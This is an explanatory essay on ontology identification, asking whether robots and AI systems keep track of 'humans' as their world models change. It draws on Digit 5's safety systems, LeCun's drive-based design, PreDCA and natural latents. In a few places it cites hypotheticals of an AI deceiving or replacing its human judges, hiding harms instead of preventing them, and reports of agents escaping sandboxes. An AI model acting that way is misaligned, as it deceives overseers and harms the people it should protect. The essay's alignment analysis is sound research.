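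Agility unveiled its humanoid robot Digit 5 on 15 September 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the robot uses new sensors and AI algorithms to detect people nearby, and it stops or sits down if needed to avoid a collision. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes a promotional video in which it sinks to its knees as someone comes round a corner. Sinking down is sensible for a two-legged robot, which could fall onto the person if it simply cut its power. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's technology chief, said the response depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected", so Digit 5 does need a category for people.

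That makes it a better test than a laser scanner, but there are no results yet. The robot ships in 2027, and Johnson's claim to have solved the problem predates its launch. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours of operation, but all those deployed work behind barriers that separate them from employees, so the hours provide evidence about the barriers and almost none about detecting people. Claims Journal adds that robots with legs are less predictable than wheeled ones and more dangerous to people nearby. Industry groups are still writing ISO 25785-1, the international safety standard for industrial robots that have to balance.

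### Independent sensors cover one another's errors

A detector doesn't have to be perfect if another one catches its misses. Suppose a camera system and a laser scanner each miss a person in one encounter out of 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same person in only one encounter out of a million.

Agility Robotics' engineers developed several layers of protection by trial and error. The third generation of their robot, Digit, had only a remote emergency stop. They then added an external safety controller, but the robot fell over if it lost contact with the controller, which created a new danger. Next they installed a separate industrial computer on board, which steps in if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. Staff on site can also intervene with a control pendant. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*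 explains that after an emergency stop, the motors stay powered until the robot has come to rest without falling. For Digit 5, the company brought in an outside supplier, FORT Robotics. Koetsier's *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (2026) reports that FORT's equipment can give the robot information about its surroundings that its own sensors don't pick up.

A separate safety system is probably the first view's best reply to de Blanc's ontological crises. A safety computer with its own sensors does not use the main system's world model. Even if that model no longer represented workers, the safety computer would still stop the robot when somebody stepped in front of it, and nobody would have to rebind anything.

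However, this protects people only from harms that stopping the robot can prevent. A safety computer can block a movement near a person, but it can't give the main system a goal about people, or correct such a goal if it has come to refer to something else.

It is also hard to make sensors fail independently. Suppose that in one encounter out of 10,000, thick steam blinds both the camera and the scanner. The rate at which both miss someone rises from one in a million to about 101 in a million, with nearly all of those failures caused by the steam. Shared design assumptions can also make both sensors fail together. If engineers set both to ignore anything below knee height, both will miss a person lying on the floor, however different their electronics are.

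Safety ratings don't fully cover whether a robot will detect a person. Performance level d, a common rating for robot safety functions, requires that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours on average. The calculation covers equipment faults, but a detector in perfect working order can still miss someone its designers never thought of.

### Engineers retest what they change

Engineers keep checking a detector after they install it. Agility Robotics sets out two principles for AI in safety functions. The first is to measure a model's performance, find the causes of its failures and manage the remaining risk. The second is to keep monitoring the model after deployment, so that engineers notice when it underperforms, encounters conditions they hadn't anticipated, or gradually loses accuracy as conditions change (model drift).

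The great advantage of this procedure is that the test lies outside the model. People label the humans in a set of images and check each new detector against those labels. They can replace the network and all its internal representations, and "person" will still mean what the annotators meant by it. Meta's engineers changed body models in much the same way, and a conversion program kept the older robot software working. On this view, rebinding is maintenance that people do competently with every new release.

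Testing to a high standard takes a lot of data. If a detector misses nobody in n independent trials, engineers can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 3/n. To show that it misses fewer than one person in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a miss, and they need to repeat them after any significant change. This is practical when a computer can replay recorded images, but much harder when a robot has to meet real people. The trials also have to resemble the conditions the robot will face.

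All of this depends on the engineers choosing when the system changes. They can keep the robot switched off until the new version passes its tests, and they know which output of the new version to compare with the old label.

### More capable systems recognise people better

The competence argument is an extrapolation from the rapid progress of systems that reconstruct human bodies from images. An AI sophisticated enough to revise its whole model of the world should be at least as good as today's detectors at noticing people, so the problem should shrink as AI advances.

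Yann LeCun pioneered the convolutional networks behind modern image recognition. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he recalls that carmakers began using these networks for automatic emergency braking within a few years of their success in 2013. He credits the technology with a 40% reduction in frontal collisions. But the study he cites is about low-speed braking in rear-end crashes between vehicles. It supports the claim that better perception saves lives, and has little bearing on recognising people.

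The argument also confuses an ability with a goal. Benchmarks measure whether a system finds people when its designers ask it to, not whether any of the system's goals depend on what it finds.

### Hard-wired drives

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) proposes a machine that learns a world model mostly by observation and acts to satisfy drives that its designers have built in. A perception module turns sensor data x into an estimate of the current state, s[0] = Enc(x). An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the states that would follow, using s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]). A cost module gives each state a number, which LeCun calls its energy, that measures the machine's discomfort. The actor adjusts the plan to make the total energy as low as it can, carries out the first action, and starts again.

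The cost has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s),  where IC(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) and TC(s) = Σⱼ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost. Each term ICᵢ is one basic drive, and the weight uᵢ sets how much that drive counts at the moment. TC is the critic, which learns to predict future values of the intrinsic cost. To train it, the machine stores past states with the intrinsic cost of each, then adjusts the critic so that its output for one state comes close to the intrinsic cost recorded some time later.

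LeCun lets the critic learn but makes the intrinsic cost immutable, closed to both learning and outside modification, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". Some of its terms would resemble pain and hunger, responding to overloaded joints or a low battery. Others would be social, making human company and praise rewarding to the machine and human pain unpleasant. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) adds that violating hard-coded behavioural constraints could also raise the cost. Bill Hibbard had proposed something similar in 2001, with machines that would learn to recognise human happiness and then value it.

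LeCun argues that giving a machine an objective is more robust than programming its behaviour directly. A fixed behaviour can fail when the environment changes, whereas a machine with an objective can find another way to satisfy it. Designers also have to hard-wire fewer assumptions, and he expects hard-wired assumptions to be brittle.

Suppose a robot with drives to limit human pain and energy use can carry a box along a short route past a worker or take a detour. The short route uses 2 units of energy and the detour 3. The world model predicts some risk of hurting the worker on the short route, which the human-pain term scores at 0.5, and no risk on the detour. The robot picks the route with the lower weighted total. With a weight of 10 on human pain and 1 on energy use, the short route totals 2 + 5 = 7 and the detour 3, so the robot takes the detour. With a weight of 1 on both, the short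 route totals 2.5, so the robot goes past the worker.

Both cases use the same terms with different weights. In LeCun's design, a separate module, the configurator, sets those weights to suit the task. Meta AI listed how to build and train the configurator among its open questions. An immutable drive against human pain would protect people only if something also stopped the configurator from reducing the drive's weight.

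The human-pain term also needs an input, the state s, which comes from perception or from the world model's predictions. The term therefore has to identify which part of s corresponds to a human in pain. LeCun names the social drives but gives no formula for any of them, and critics of the proposal regard this step as its main unsolved problem. A robot's person detector doesn't solve it by itself, because it detects people in current camera images, while the intrinsic cost must also evaluate predicted futures that exist only in the world model's representation.

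### Safety as engineering

LeCun has since described these drives as guardrails. In August 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts, and LeCun replied that this was a simpler version of his own idea. The Decoder reported that he wants to build AI systems that can only pursue the goals people give them, within hard-wired limits. The main limits would be empathy and subservience to humans. Many simple rules would come below them, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm around when people are nearby.

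Engineers already know how to implement such simple rules. The packing robot that slows down as its operator approaches follows one, and Digit 5 is supposed to follow several. Experience with robots therefore supports the bottom layer of LeCun's scheme, but it supports the top layer much less, since stopping for a person requires neither empathy nor any notion of whose orders to obey.

In the autumn of 2026, LeCun applied the same outlook to AI in general. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, interviewed him about recent incidents in which AI agents had gone rogue. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, LeCun blamed leaks in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. That would make the incidents ordinary engineering faults. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he called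 an AI takeover science fiction at a press conference in Seoul on 12 October. He argued that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. He also expects AI to advance gradually across many fields, which would give engineers time to correct mistakes. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* records an earlier version of the comparison, in which he expected AI with built-in guardrails to be safe by construction and likened the remaining risk to that of flying.

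Aviation is a good precedent for the first view. Engineers made a dangerous technology very safe by testing designs, adding backups and investigating crashes, without waiting for a complete theory of everything that could go wrong. But regulators certify a particular design, and a manufacturer needs approval to change it. The machine in LeCun's 2022 paper can adjust its world model after each action, while it is in service.

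## The case that the problem is only deferred

A machine that revises its world model while in service gives engineers no chance to retest it first. People who think that robotics has only deferred the identification problem have machines like this in mind. Their argument comes from writing on ontology identification, which seldom mentions robots. Applied to a person detector, it has three premises and a conclusion:

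1. Designers fixed the detector's categories before the robot began to work.
2. A capable AI plans with its own world model, and nobody chose that model's categories.
3. Nothing in the detector specifies which part of the AI's world model "person" refers to.
4. Therefore, the detector's success under one ontology is no evidence that "person" will refer to people under the next.

Premises 1 and 2 are empirical. Today's robots clearly confirm the claim about designers. The claim about capable AI is partly a prediction, although planning systems with learned world models already exist. Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect powerful AI to be lethal, goes much further and calls an AI's concepts utterly alien. The argument requires only that nobody chose the categories, because then nobody can assume that one of them is "person".

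Premise 3 holds because a detector's only output is boxes on an image. If engineers feed those boxes to a planning AI as an extra sensor, its world model will learn what makes boxes appear, which includes people, posters of people and the detector's own quirks. A box's label doesn't specify which of these the goal is about. The goal also has to cover predicted futures, as LeCun's human-pain term does, and there are no camera images of those. The AI could generate images of each future and run the detector on them, but it would then be choosing futures that look as if they contain people.

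The conclusion that detectors' success is no evidence about the next ontology is too strong. It would hold only if detectors were equally likely to work well whether or not the next ontology has a category for people. But people may be a natural category, which would make them both easy to detect and likely to reappear in any good world model. Suppose detectors have a 99% chance of working well if the next ontology has a category for people, and a 90% chance if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, someone who gave that category a 50% chance of appearing should raise this to about 52% on learning that detectors work well, so their success is weak evidence that the category will appear.

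### Losing track of the programmers

As a safeguard, the AI could ask its programmers whenever it is unsure how to reinterpret its goal. But it would have to identify them first, and its definition of "programmer" can fail in the same way as the rest of the goal when its world model changes. If the definition describes programmers as bodies made of carbon atoms, an AI whose new model contains only quantum fields will find nothing that matches it.

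A fixed channel, such as a terminal, would let the AI send its question without finding anyone. But the AI would have to accept any reply as the answer, even if Wentworth's cat had typed it.

The programmers could also inspect the AI's model without waiting for the AI to ask them anything, much as engineers retest a detector. This works whether or not the AI can find the programmers, but they would have to be able to read the model and inspect it again after every change of ontology. The worry about lost programmers therefore applies mainly to an AI that revises its model in service and decides for itself when to ask, and has little force for a system that engineers switch off for each update.

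### Rebinding as a moral decision

Suppose the AI can find its programmers, and its new world model describes minds as brain regions and abilities. Someone now has to decide which of these make a person. Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours, with a smaller frontal cortex. They can plan and feel empathy, but they lack recursive language, the ability to build phrases inside other phrases without limit. If the AI rebinds "person" to anything that can plan and empathise, it will count chimpanzees as persons, but requiring recursive language would exclude newborn babies as well as chimpanzees.

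The two definitions agree about nearly every adult human, so no number of examples of ordinary adults will show which one the programmers meant. If nobody decides, the AI's rebinding procedure will choose between them by default. De Blanc's procedure, for example, picks the translation that brings the predictions of the old and new models closest together. Applied to "person", it would decide the moral status of chimpanzees by how closely those predictions match.

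Programmers could limit the damage by having the AI rebind the clear cases automatically and refer the doubtful ones to people. The doubtful cases hardly matter for many robots. A warehouse robot, for example, can stop for chimpanzees as well as for humans. The example shows that rebinding is partly a moral task, but gives no reason to think that an AI would stop recognizing ordinary adults as human.

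### Pointing at causes

A goal such as "keep people safe" is about people themselves, but a training signal is computed from what a camera records, or from the accompanying labels and rewards. *AGI Ruin* claims (item 19) that nobody knows how to use such signals to give an AI a goal about particular things in its environment, rather than about "relatively shallow functions of the sense data and reward".

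Any score that depends only on sensor readings must be the same for two worlds that produce the same readings. One of them might contain healthy people, and the other a screen in front of the camera playing a recording of them. Yudkowsky stresses that this is a fact about the world, so it holds for every AI. Rewards from human judges don't remove the difficulty, because an AI can also earn a high reward by deceiving the judges or replacing them.

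The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy works on a general theory of intelligent agents. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she calls a version of this difficulty the problem of value ontology. An agent may care about something it never observes directly, such as how many people suffer from malaria, whereas the standard theory defines goals over observations. The obvious workaround is to give each observation o the average utility of the worlds that could lie behind it:

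U′(o) = E[U(w) | o]

Suppose the utility is the number of healthy people in a building, and the camera shows ten. The AI thinks there is a 90% chance that the people are there and a 10% chance that it is watching a recording of a building that is now empty. The observation gets a score of 9, which is wrong in both worlds. Kosoy objects that guaranteeing a good averaged score doesn't guarantee good results in the AI's actual world. Also, two agents with different sensors have different sets of possible observations, so the theory can't express that their goals agree.

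Programmers who look for people in the AI's world model instead of its sensor readings may not be able to find them, because a model can predict very well and still be unreadable. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, considers every program that could have produced its observations. The programmers know what such a program's output means because it has to match the camera's format. But the program can represent the world internally in any way, and no general rule exists for finding the people in that representation.

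Yudkowsky concedes that an AI could still end up with a goal about its environment by accident. Human goals are at least partly about the environment, although people also learn only through their senses. His argument shows that a training score can't by itself distinguish a goal about people from a goal about images of people. Which goal a given training process will produce is a separate, empirical question.

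### Finding the person behind the AI

Some researchers who accept the deferral argument want to identify humans by their causal role instead of their appearance. An AI's programmers, for example, are the agents who caused its code to exist, whatever they turn out to be made of. If the world model is written in a language that represents causes explicitly, a program can search it for whatever fills that role, and engineers can rerun the program each time the model changes.

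Kosoy's proposal along these lines is PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. It builds on Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which sets out a theory for agents that reason about both the physical world and the results of computations. Each of an agent's hypotheses can have its own physical ontology. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform identifies which computations the physical world is running. Roughly, it tests whether the world would look different if a program gave a different output. If a robot turns left when a program outputs 0 and right when it outputs 1, something in the world is running that program. The theory also treats a person's decision-making as a computation, so in principle the AI could find it whether a hypothesis describes the world in terms of atoms or quantum fields.

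Under PreDCA, the AI first looks for precursors, which are agents that could have prevented it from existing. The person who switched it on is one, but so is a cat that could have chewed through the power cable. The AI then has to work out which precursor is its user, for instance by choosing the one in closest causal contact with it. It infers what the user wants from what the user did before the AI existed, so it can't change its own goal by manipulating the user.

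*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) adapts the idea to an AI with a learned neural world model, like the game-playing system EfficientZero. The world model learns only to predict observations, and it represents each situation as a list of numbers called a latent state. A program called the Agentometer searches the model for agents, and a classifier identifies the operator, the person whose wishes the AI should follow. The Utiliscope then infers the operator's utility function, which assigns a value to each sequence of latent states, and an action selector searches for the actions with the best predicted results. As the world model improves, the AI infers the utility function again, so it never has to translate an old goal into the updated model's terms.

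Both proposals use the same measure of intelligence. In simplified form, the intelligence of a policy π with respect to a utility function U is

g(π, U) = −log₂ Pr[U(π′) ≥ U(π)]

where π′ is a policy chosen at random and U(π) is the utility that π can expect to achieve. The fewer random policies do as well as π, the higher g is. The probability that the operator has utility function U is then proportional to

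2^(g(π, U) − K(U))

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. Simple goals therefore start with an advantage.

Suppose a nurse makes ten yes-or-no decisions, and the 1,024 possible policies are equally likely. Only four of them, including the nurse's, keep the patient alive. For the goal "keep the patient alive", g is 8, and if K is 5, the weight is 2³ = 8. Only one policy satisfies the goal "make exactly these ten decisions", so g is 10. If K is 12 for this goal, the weight is 2⁻², or a quarter. The Utiliscope would give the goal of keeping the patient alive 32 times as much weight.

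The penalty for complexity exists because any behaviour is perfect under a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour. Some researchers concluded from this that nobody can infer values from behaviour alone, but Kosoy disagrees. A critic of PreDCA pointed out that the penalty may be too weak for a long record. For the goal "act exactly as this person does", g rises by one bit with every yes-or-no decision, while K stops growing once it includes a full description of their brain. After enough decisions by someone who makes mistakes, this goal will outweigh the true one.

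The adapted method needs three inputs that nobody can yet provide: a list of the computations in the world model, a classifier that recognises the operator among them, and a way to replace the operator's policy with another and predict the results. *Finding Goals in the World Model* acknowledges that it is unclear, even in principle, how to identify all the computations in a neural network's world model. The paper does implement a simple example with very small sets of policies, goals and environments.

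Its Agentometer could also choose the wrong agent. A chess program pursues a simple goal and beats nearly every random policy at it, so it could easily score higher than a person. The team lists evolution and thermometers as other possible mistakes, and relies on the classifier to exclude them. Building that classifier is a harder form of the robot engineer's task, because someone has to specify what distinguishes a human among computations in a neural network instead of shapes in an image.

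PreDCA's precursor rule makes this easier by excluding chess programs that had nothing to do with creating the AI, but the cat still qualifies. An AI might also conclude that it lives in a simulation, if that is the simplest explanation of its observations, and treat whoever runs the simulation as its precursor. Kosoy proposed that the AI discard any hypothesis with a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. She suggested recognising the humans with a very rough model based on neuroscience, but had no concrete plan for the classifier at the time.

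A commenter on *Finding Goals in the World Model* asked why anyone with a working Agentometer would need the rest of the method, since they could just look for the agent that becomes active in the world model when the AI talks to its operator. The commenter added that the Agentometer would presumably stop working if the AI stopped representing the operator as an agent and used some better description instead. This second point is more damaging, because it means the method survives a change of ontology only if the new ontology still contains agents.

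In her 2023 account, Kosoy renames PreDCA "Physicalist Superimitation" and says most of the work still lies ahead. She wants to prove that a design is aligned, given explicit assumptions, and compares this to cryptography, where a provably secure protocol doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. She has since said that a successor, computational superimitation, would need far more theory and testing before anyone used it to build a superintelligent AI.

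*An Anthropic Principle for Formulations of AI Alignment* looks for the well-integrated computational power of agents that could confront the alignment problem, rather than formalising humans or their values. That criterion might well include advanced AIs and leave out small children.

### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if a change in the effects of its actions would change its behaviour. A rock that happens to block a pipe greatly reduces the flow of water, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't behave differently if the pipe were wider.

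The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so its actual position (X) matches its choice only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the mouse gets a reward (U) for finding it. The mouse finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left. If experimenters put the cheese on the left 90% of the time, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start choosing left. It will also switch if they make the ice so slippery that it usually ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose.

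The experimenters cut causal links to separate what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. If they make the reward independent of the mouse's position, the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, so position mattered only as a means. The reward has no further effects to cut, and the mouse keeps responding to changes in where the cheese is. An algorithm uses results like these to label D as a decision and U as the goal behind it. Kenton and colleagues prove that it labels everything correctly under five assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available policy.

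The method requires someone to choose the variables first. Experimenters must also be able to measure and change each one, and to let the agent learn about the changes. Kenton and colleagues offer advice on choosing variables but no procedure, and they acknowledge that the choice affects the answer. If a model leaves out a decision, the algorithm labels that decision's direct effects as decisions instead. This dependence on the choice of variables is a serious limitation for ontology identification, because an AI that adopts a new ontology adopts new variables, and the same test may then pick out different agents.

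The answer also depends on where the experimenters draw a system's boundary. If a heater starts to cool the room, an existing thermostat won't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known this, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent.

A more worrying error occurs in assistance games. Kenton and colleagues considered one in which a human and a robot each make two decisions and share a reward. The algorithm separates agents by their goals, so it assigns all four decisions to a single agent and can't distinguish the human from the robot. Kenton and colleagues hope to fix this by changing how the algorithm groups decisions.

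Even a perfect version of the test would find agents, and not all agents are human. Mice and companies pass it. A patient under general anaesthetic presumably fails it, since they can't adapt to anything, yet a goal of keeping humans safe has to cover them.

### Whether any reference has a guarantee

The best reply to the deferral argument is that it may set a standard that human language doesn't meet either. Nobody can guarantee that their concepts will survive every future discovery, yet people still refer to things and care about them. As Demski and Garrabrant observed, people keep their values through major changes in physics, even if some wonder how love or free will could exist in a world made of atoms.

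*The Pointer Resolution Problem* gives a historical example. An eighteenth-century altruist deciding whether to eat meat asks you whether animals have souls. You could explain modern theories of moral status, or work out what the altruist cares about and just say yes or no. "Soul" may not correspond to anything in your ontology, but you can still answer the question usefully.

Commenters disagreed about how reassuring this is. One thought that theories of moral status are about as confused as the idea of souls. Another argued that nobody can directly measure how well an ontology fits reality, because experiments only test predictions. For example, a particle accelerator can establish what a Higgs boson does, but not what it really is. A third replied that major scientific revolutions have become rarer despite the growing number of scientists, which suggests that our ontology now fits much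 of the world fairly well. That commenter added that the AI's ontology doesn't have to match ours, as long as the AI understands what we mean.

If nobody can verify the fit of any ontology, it is unreasonable to reject a method for AI just because it lacks that guarantee. A fairer test is whether the AI would reinterpret "human" about as reliably as a well-meaning person would. The altruist's case depends on a person who understood the question and wanted to help, and an AI that pursues its goal exactly as written has no such interpreter. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* itself treats vague concepts as a danger. If engineers direct an AI towards a loosely defined concept, it may behave well for a while, then learn finer distinctions and extend the concept in a way nobody intended.

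### Christiano's doubt

Paul Christiano, who later worked on eliciting latent knowledge (getting an AI to report what it knows), agreed that any solution to alignment must deal with ontology identification. For that reason, he doubted it was worth solving separately. He thought it was harder to infer what people want from their imperfect behaviour, and suspected that problem had no well-defined answer. The ways he knew to avoid that problem express everything in terms of human behaviour, and would avoid ontology identification too.

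Others have compared ontology identification to the no-free-lunch theorems, which prove that no learning algorithm does best on every possible problem. Every successful algorithm gets around these theorems, but engineers rarely make progress by thinking about them. A defender of separate work on ontology identification replied that researchers have watched learning algorithms generalise well many times, but haven't seen comparable evidence that AIs will translate human concepts correctly by default.

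Kosoy defended separate work for a different reason. She thought researchers lacked the basic theory to tackle AI safety directly, and that problems of this kind gave them a way to start building that theory. Another researcher, who came to share much of Christiano's doubt, still saw a use for solving easier versions, such as building AIs that carry out concrete physical tasks.

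## The case that learning supplies the concept

The third view is that learning will supply the concept of a human. People cause much of what happens in a street, a hospital or a factory, so a system has to keep track of them to predict what happens there. On this view, it will keep doing so as its world model changes, because the concept stays useful. A person detector or a body template is then a temporary aid for a system that still knows little.

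This helps with goals only if different learners arrive at nearly the same concept and a goal has some way to refer to it.

### What human goals are about

*The Pointers Problem* attributes the difficulty of referring to things to latent variables, which a model infers instead of observing. People's eyes receive light, for example, and from it they infer trees, cars and other people. The paper argues that human values mostly concern these inferred things. Someone can want a stranger to be happy without ever meeting them or finding out whether they are. An AI that merely convinced that person the stranger was happy would have failed, because they want the stranger to actually be happy. Similarly, an AI that asked people to rank pictures of possible worlds might learn to keep massacres out of the news instead of preventing them.

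An AI that wants to help therefore inherits the human's mistakes if it plans with the human's world model, but if it plans with its own, that model may not include the things the human cares about. Wentworth's extreme case is a person who values the happiness of ghosts, which don't exist for the AI to look after. However, even an alien with a very unfamiliar world model could notice that trees are a repeating pattern, and that examining one helps to predict the next. The same is presumably true of humans, since there are eight billion of them and knowing about one helps to predict the others.

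The natural abstraction hypothesis generalises this, holding that a wide variety of minds learning about the same environment will converge on roughly the same high-level concepts. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024) supports it with an argument about how children learn words. A one-megabyte image has eight million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images. To learn an arbitrary rule for which of them show dogs, a child would need about that many labelled examples. Children need between one and five, so they must have almost fully worked out the category before anyone names it.

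A commenter replied that a child who learns "dog" already knows about animals, heads and legs, and has only a few differences left to notice. That fits the argument, because the child learned most of those things without labels. But children share a type of brain and body with the adults who teach them, so their success is weaker evidence about AI. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* (2026), a sympathetic introduction to this research, acknowledges that nobody yet knows how far the pattern extends to other kinds of agents. Dogs and people often live in the same house, but a commenter on the companion piece, *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), mentions studies in which dogs sort objects more by size and texture, while people sort them by shape.

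### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, gave the idea a precise form. Take some parts of the world, X₁, X₂ and so on, and a variable Λ that summarises something about them. Λ is a natural latent over those parts if it meets two conditions:

1. Mediation: the parts are independent of each other given Λ. For two parts, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
2. Redundancy: an observer can still recover Λ when any one part is missing.

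Wentworth and Lorell use a stronger version of redundancy, in which each part alone determines Λ. With only two parts, the stronger and weaker versions are the same.

Suppose a camera films a factory worker in the morning and again in the afternoon, and Λ is the worker's identity. Either recording is enough to identify the worker, which satisfies redundancy. Once you know who it is, you can learn almost nothing more about the afternoon recording from the morning one, which satisfies mediation. The exception is clothing. If the worker wears the same green jacket all day, both recordings show it, so the natural latent is the worker's identity together with the jacket.

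Natural latents don't always exist. Three flips of a biased coin are independent given the bias, but one or two flips are too few to work out the bias. If 1,000 flips are split into two batches, each batch gives a good estimate of the bias, so the bias is an approximate natural latent over the batches.

The main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with completely different latents, Λ^A and Λ^B. Each latent must satisfy mediation, meaning it accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

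Any information the two recordings share must be in Bob's latent, because the recordings are independent given it. If Alice's latent is natural, both recordings contain it, so Bob's latent must determine it. For the other direction, Bob could use the entire morning recording as his latent, because once it is known, the morning recording can give no further information about the afternoon. Alice's latent must then be a function of the morning recording alone. Bob could equally have used the afternoon recording, so her latent must be a function of each recording alone, which is the redundancy condition.

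The theorem also applies when its conditions hold only approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then flips it another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about whether heads or tails came up more often in the first, where a complete toss-up would be 1 bit. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves an average uncertainty of no more than about 0.12 bits about the same majority.

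This is the best theoretical support for the third view. In the earlier example, an AI stopped representing factory workers separately. If it still predicts both recordings as well as before, and its new representation accounts for everything they share, then that representation must determine who the worker is, so it still contains the information needed for a goal about workers after the change of ontology.

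The theorem applies only if the AI still makes those predictions, and an AI that cares only about workload might stop predicting faces. The theorem also requires both agents to divide the world into the same parts. It proves that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists but doesn't provide that function. Wentworth and Lorell write that agents who want to communicate still have the hard work of figuring out which words refer to which latents.

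### Which latent is a human?

The latent depends on which parts are chosen, so the same person yields several latents. If the parts are simultaneous views from different cameras, they share the position and posture of a body. Pose estimation computes roughly this latent, which a mannequin would also have. If the parts are recordings from different days, they share the face, build, voice and gait that identify an individual, but not posture or clothes.

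For a species, the parts have to be groups of its members. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* points out that a single dog can't reveal the general properties of dogs, because it may have three legs. Two random groups of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs would each reveal nearly the same general properties, and the same should hold for people. Deciding whether a particular thing is a human is a different calculation, in which the parts are its features. Its face, voice, gait and genome will usually all indicate the same answer.

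Agents are a harder case. If the parts are batches of a person's choices on different occasions, what they have in common is that person's wants and beliefs. The batches must be large because one choice reveals little. Companies and chess programs presumably have latents of this kind too. *A Test Suite for Concepts* says the literature is too loose about the difference between a category and an individual. It proposes working through examples that include dogs in general and one dog called Fido, but leaves the question of their agency for later.

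A goal of keeping humans safe needs more than one concept of a human. The AI needs the concept of the species to decide who counts, the individual to notice if somebody has gone missing, and the agent to find out what people want. Even if it represented all of these accurately, its goal could still refer to the wrong concept, such as bodies in human postures. Natural latents may reduce the candidates from a vast number to a handful, which would be real progress, but somebody would still have to choose among them.

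The clusters also give little help with doubtful cases that have only some human features, such as a waxwork with a human face but no genome, or an embryo with a human genome but no human face. Chimpanzees form their own cluster, so a latent for the human species would exclude them, and a biological fact would then settle the programmers' moral question about persons. The clusters can also change. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* notes that if people built enough vehicles unlike today's minivans and pickup trucks, the natural categories of vehicle would change. Lifelike androids could change the category of humans in the same way.

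A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* objected that no single atom reveals whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so "this is a dog" isn't redundant across atoms. Wentworth agreed that the strong condition, which requires each part alone to reveal the concept, is wrong for most everyday concepts. The weaker condition requires only that the concept be recoverable with any one part missing. That is too weak, since people can recognise a dog with far more than one atom missing. He would like something in between, such as recognising the dog from most random samples of 2% of its atoms, but the obvious version has contrived counterexamples. Until someone finds the right condition, the theorem applies to "human" only when the parts are large and informative, like whole recordings.

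### Newborns and faces

Human infants learn what people look like, and they seem to be born with a tendency to follow faces that helps them do it. In *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975) showed moving patterns to 40 newborns who had a median age of nine minutes and had never seen a real face. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a proper face than either of two scrambled faces or a blank.

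*CONSPEC and CONLERN* (Morton and Johnson, 1991) reports that psychologists largely ignored this result. It was hard to reconcile with evidence that one-month-old babies have no preference for faces. Daphne Maurer and a colleague partly replicated the result in 1983. Newborns' eyes followed the face further than a badly scrambled one, but no further than a moderately scrambled one, and the difference in head turning didn't reappear.

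Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues (1991), in *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*, tried again with 24 babies, on average 37 minutes old. Each baby lay on an experimenter's lap under a large protractor while she slowly moved a head-shaped board to one side, about 20 cm from the baby's face. The board showed a face, a scrambled face or no features. The experimenter saw only its blank back, so she didn't know which pattern the baby saw. The babies' eyes followed the face for 48 degrees on average, the scrambled face for 40 and the blank for 21. Adding features to a blank head therefore increased tracking by 19 degrees, and putting them in the right places added only another 8.

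The team then showed older infants still pictures on a screen. Fourteen infants aged about five weeks looked equally long at faces and at altered versions. Infants of ten weeks looked longest at the face, while 12 of the 15 infants aged 19 weeks looked at it least. The team also tested infants in a slowly rotating chair, so that they had to turn their heads to keep a picture in view, as the newborns had. With this method, the preference for faces faded during the second month.

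Morton and Johnson explained the pattern with two mechanisms. CONSPEC is inborn information about the structure of a face, and it makes newborns turn towards anything that fits. CONLERN learns what other members of the species look like, but doesn't affect where infants look until they are about two months old. CONSPEC acts as an evolved prior for identifying humans. It can be very crude, because its function is to expose CONLERN to plenty of faces. In *The two-process theory of face processing*, Johnson, Senju and Tomalski (2014) describe this as tutoring, and report that three dark blobs in roughly the positions of the eyes and mouth may be enough to attract a newborn.

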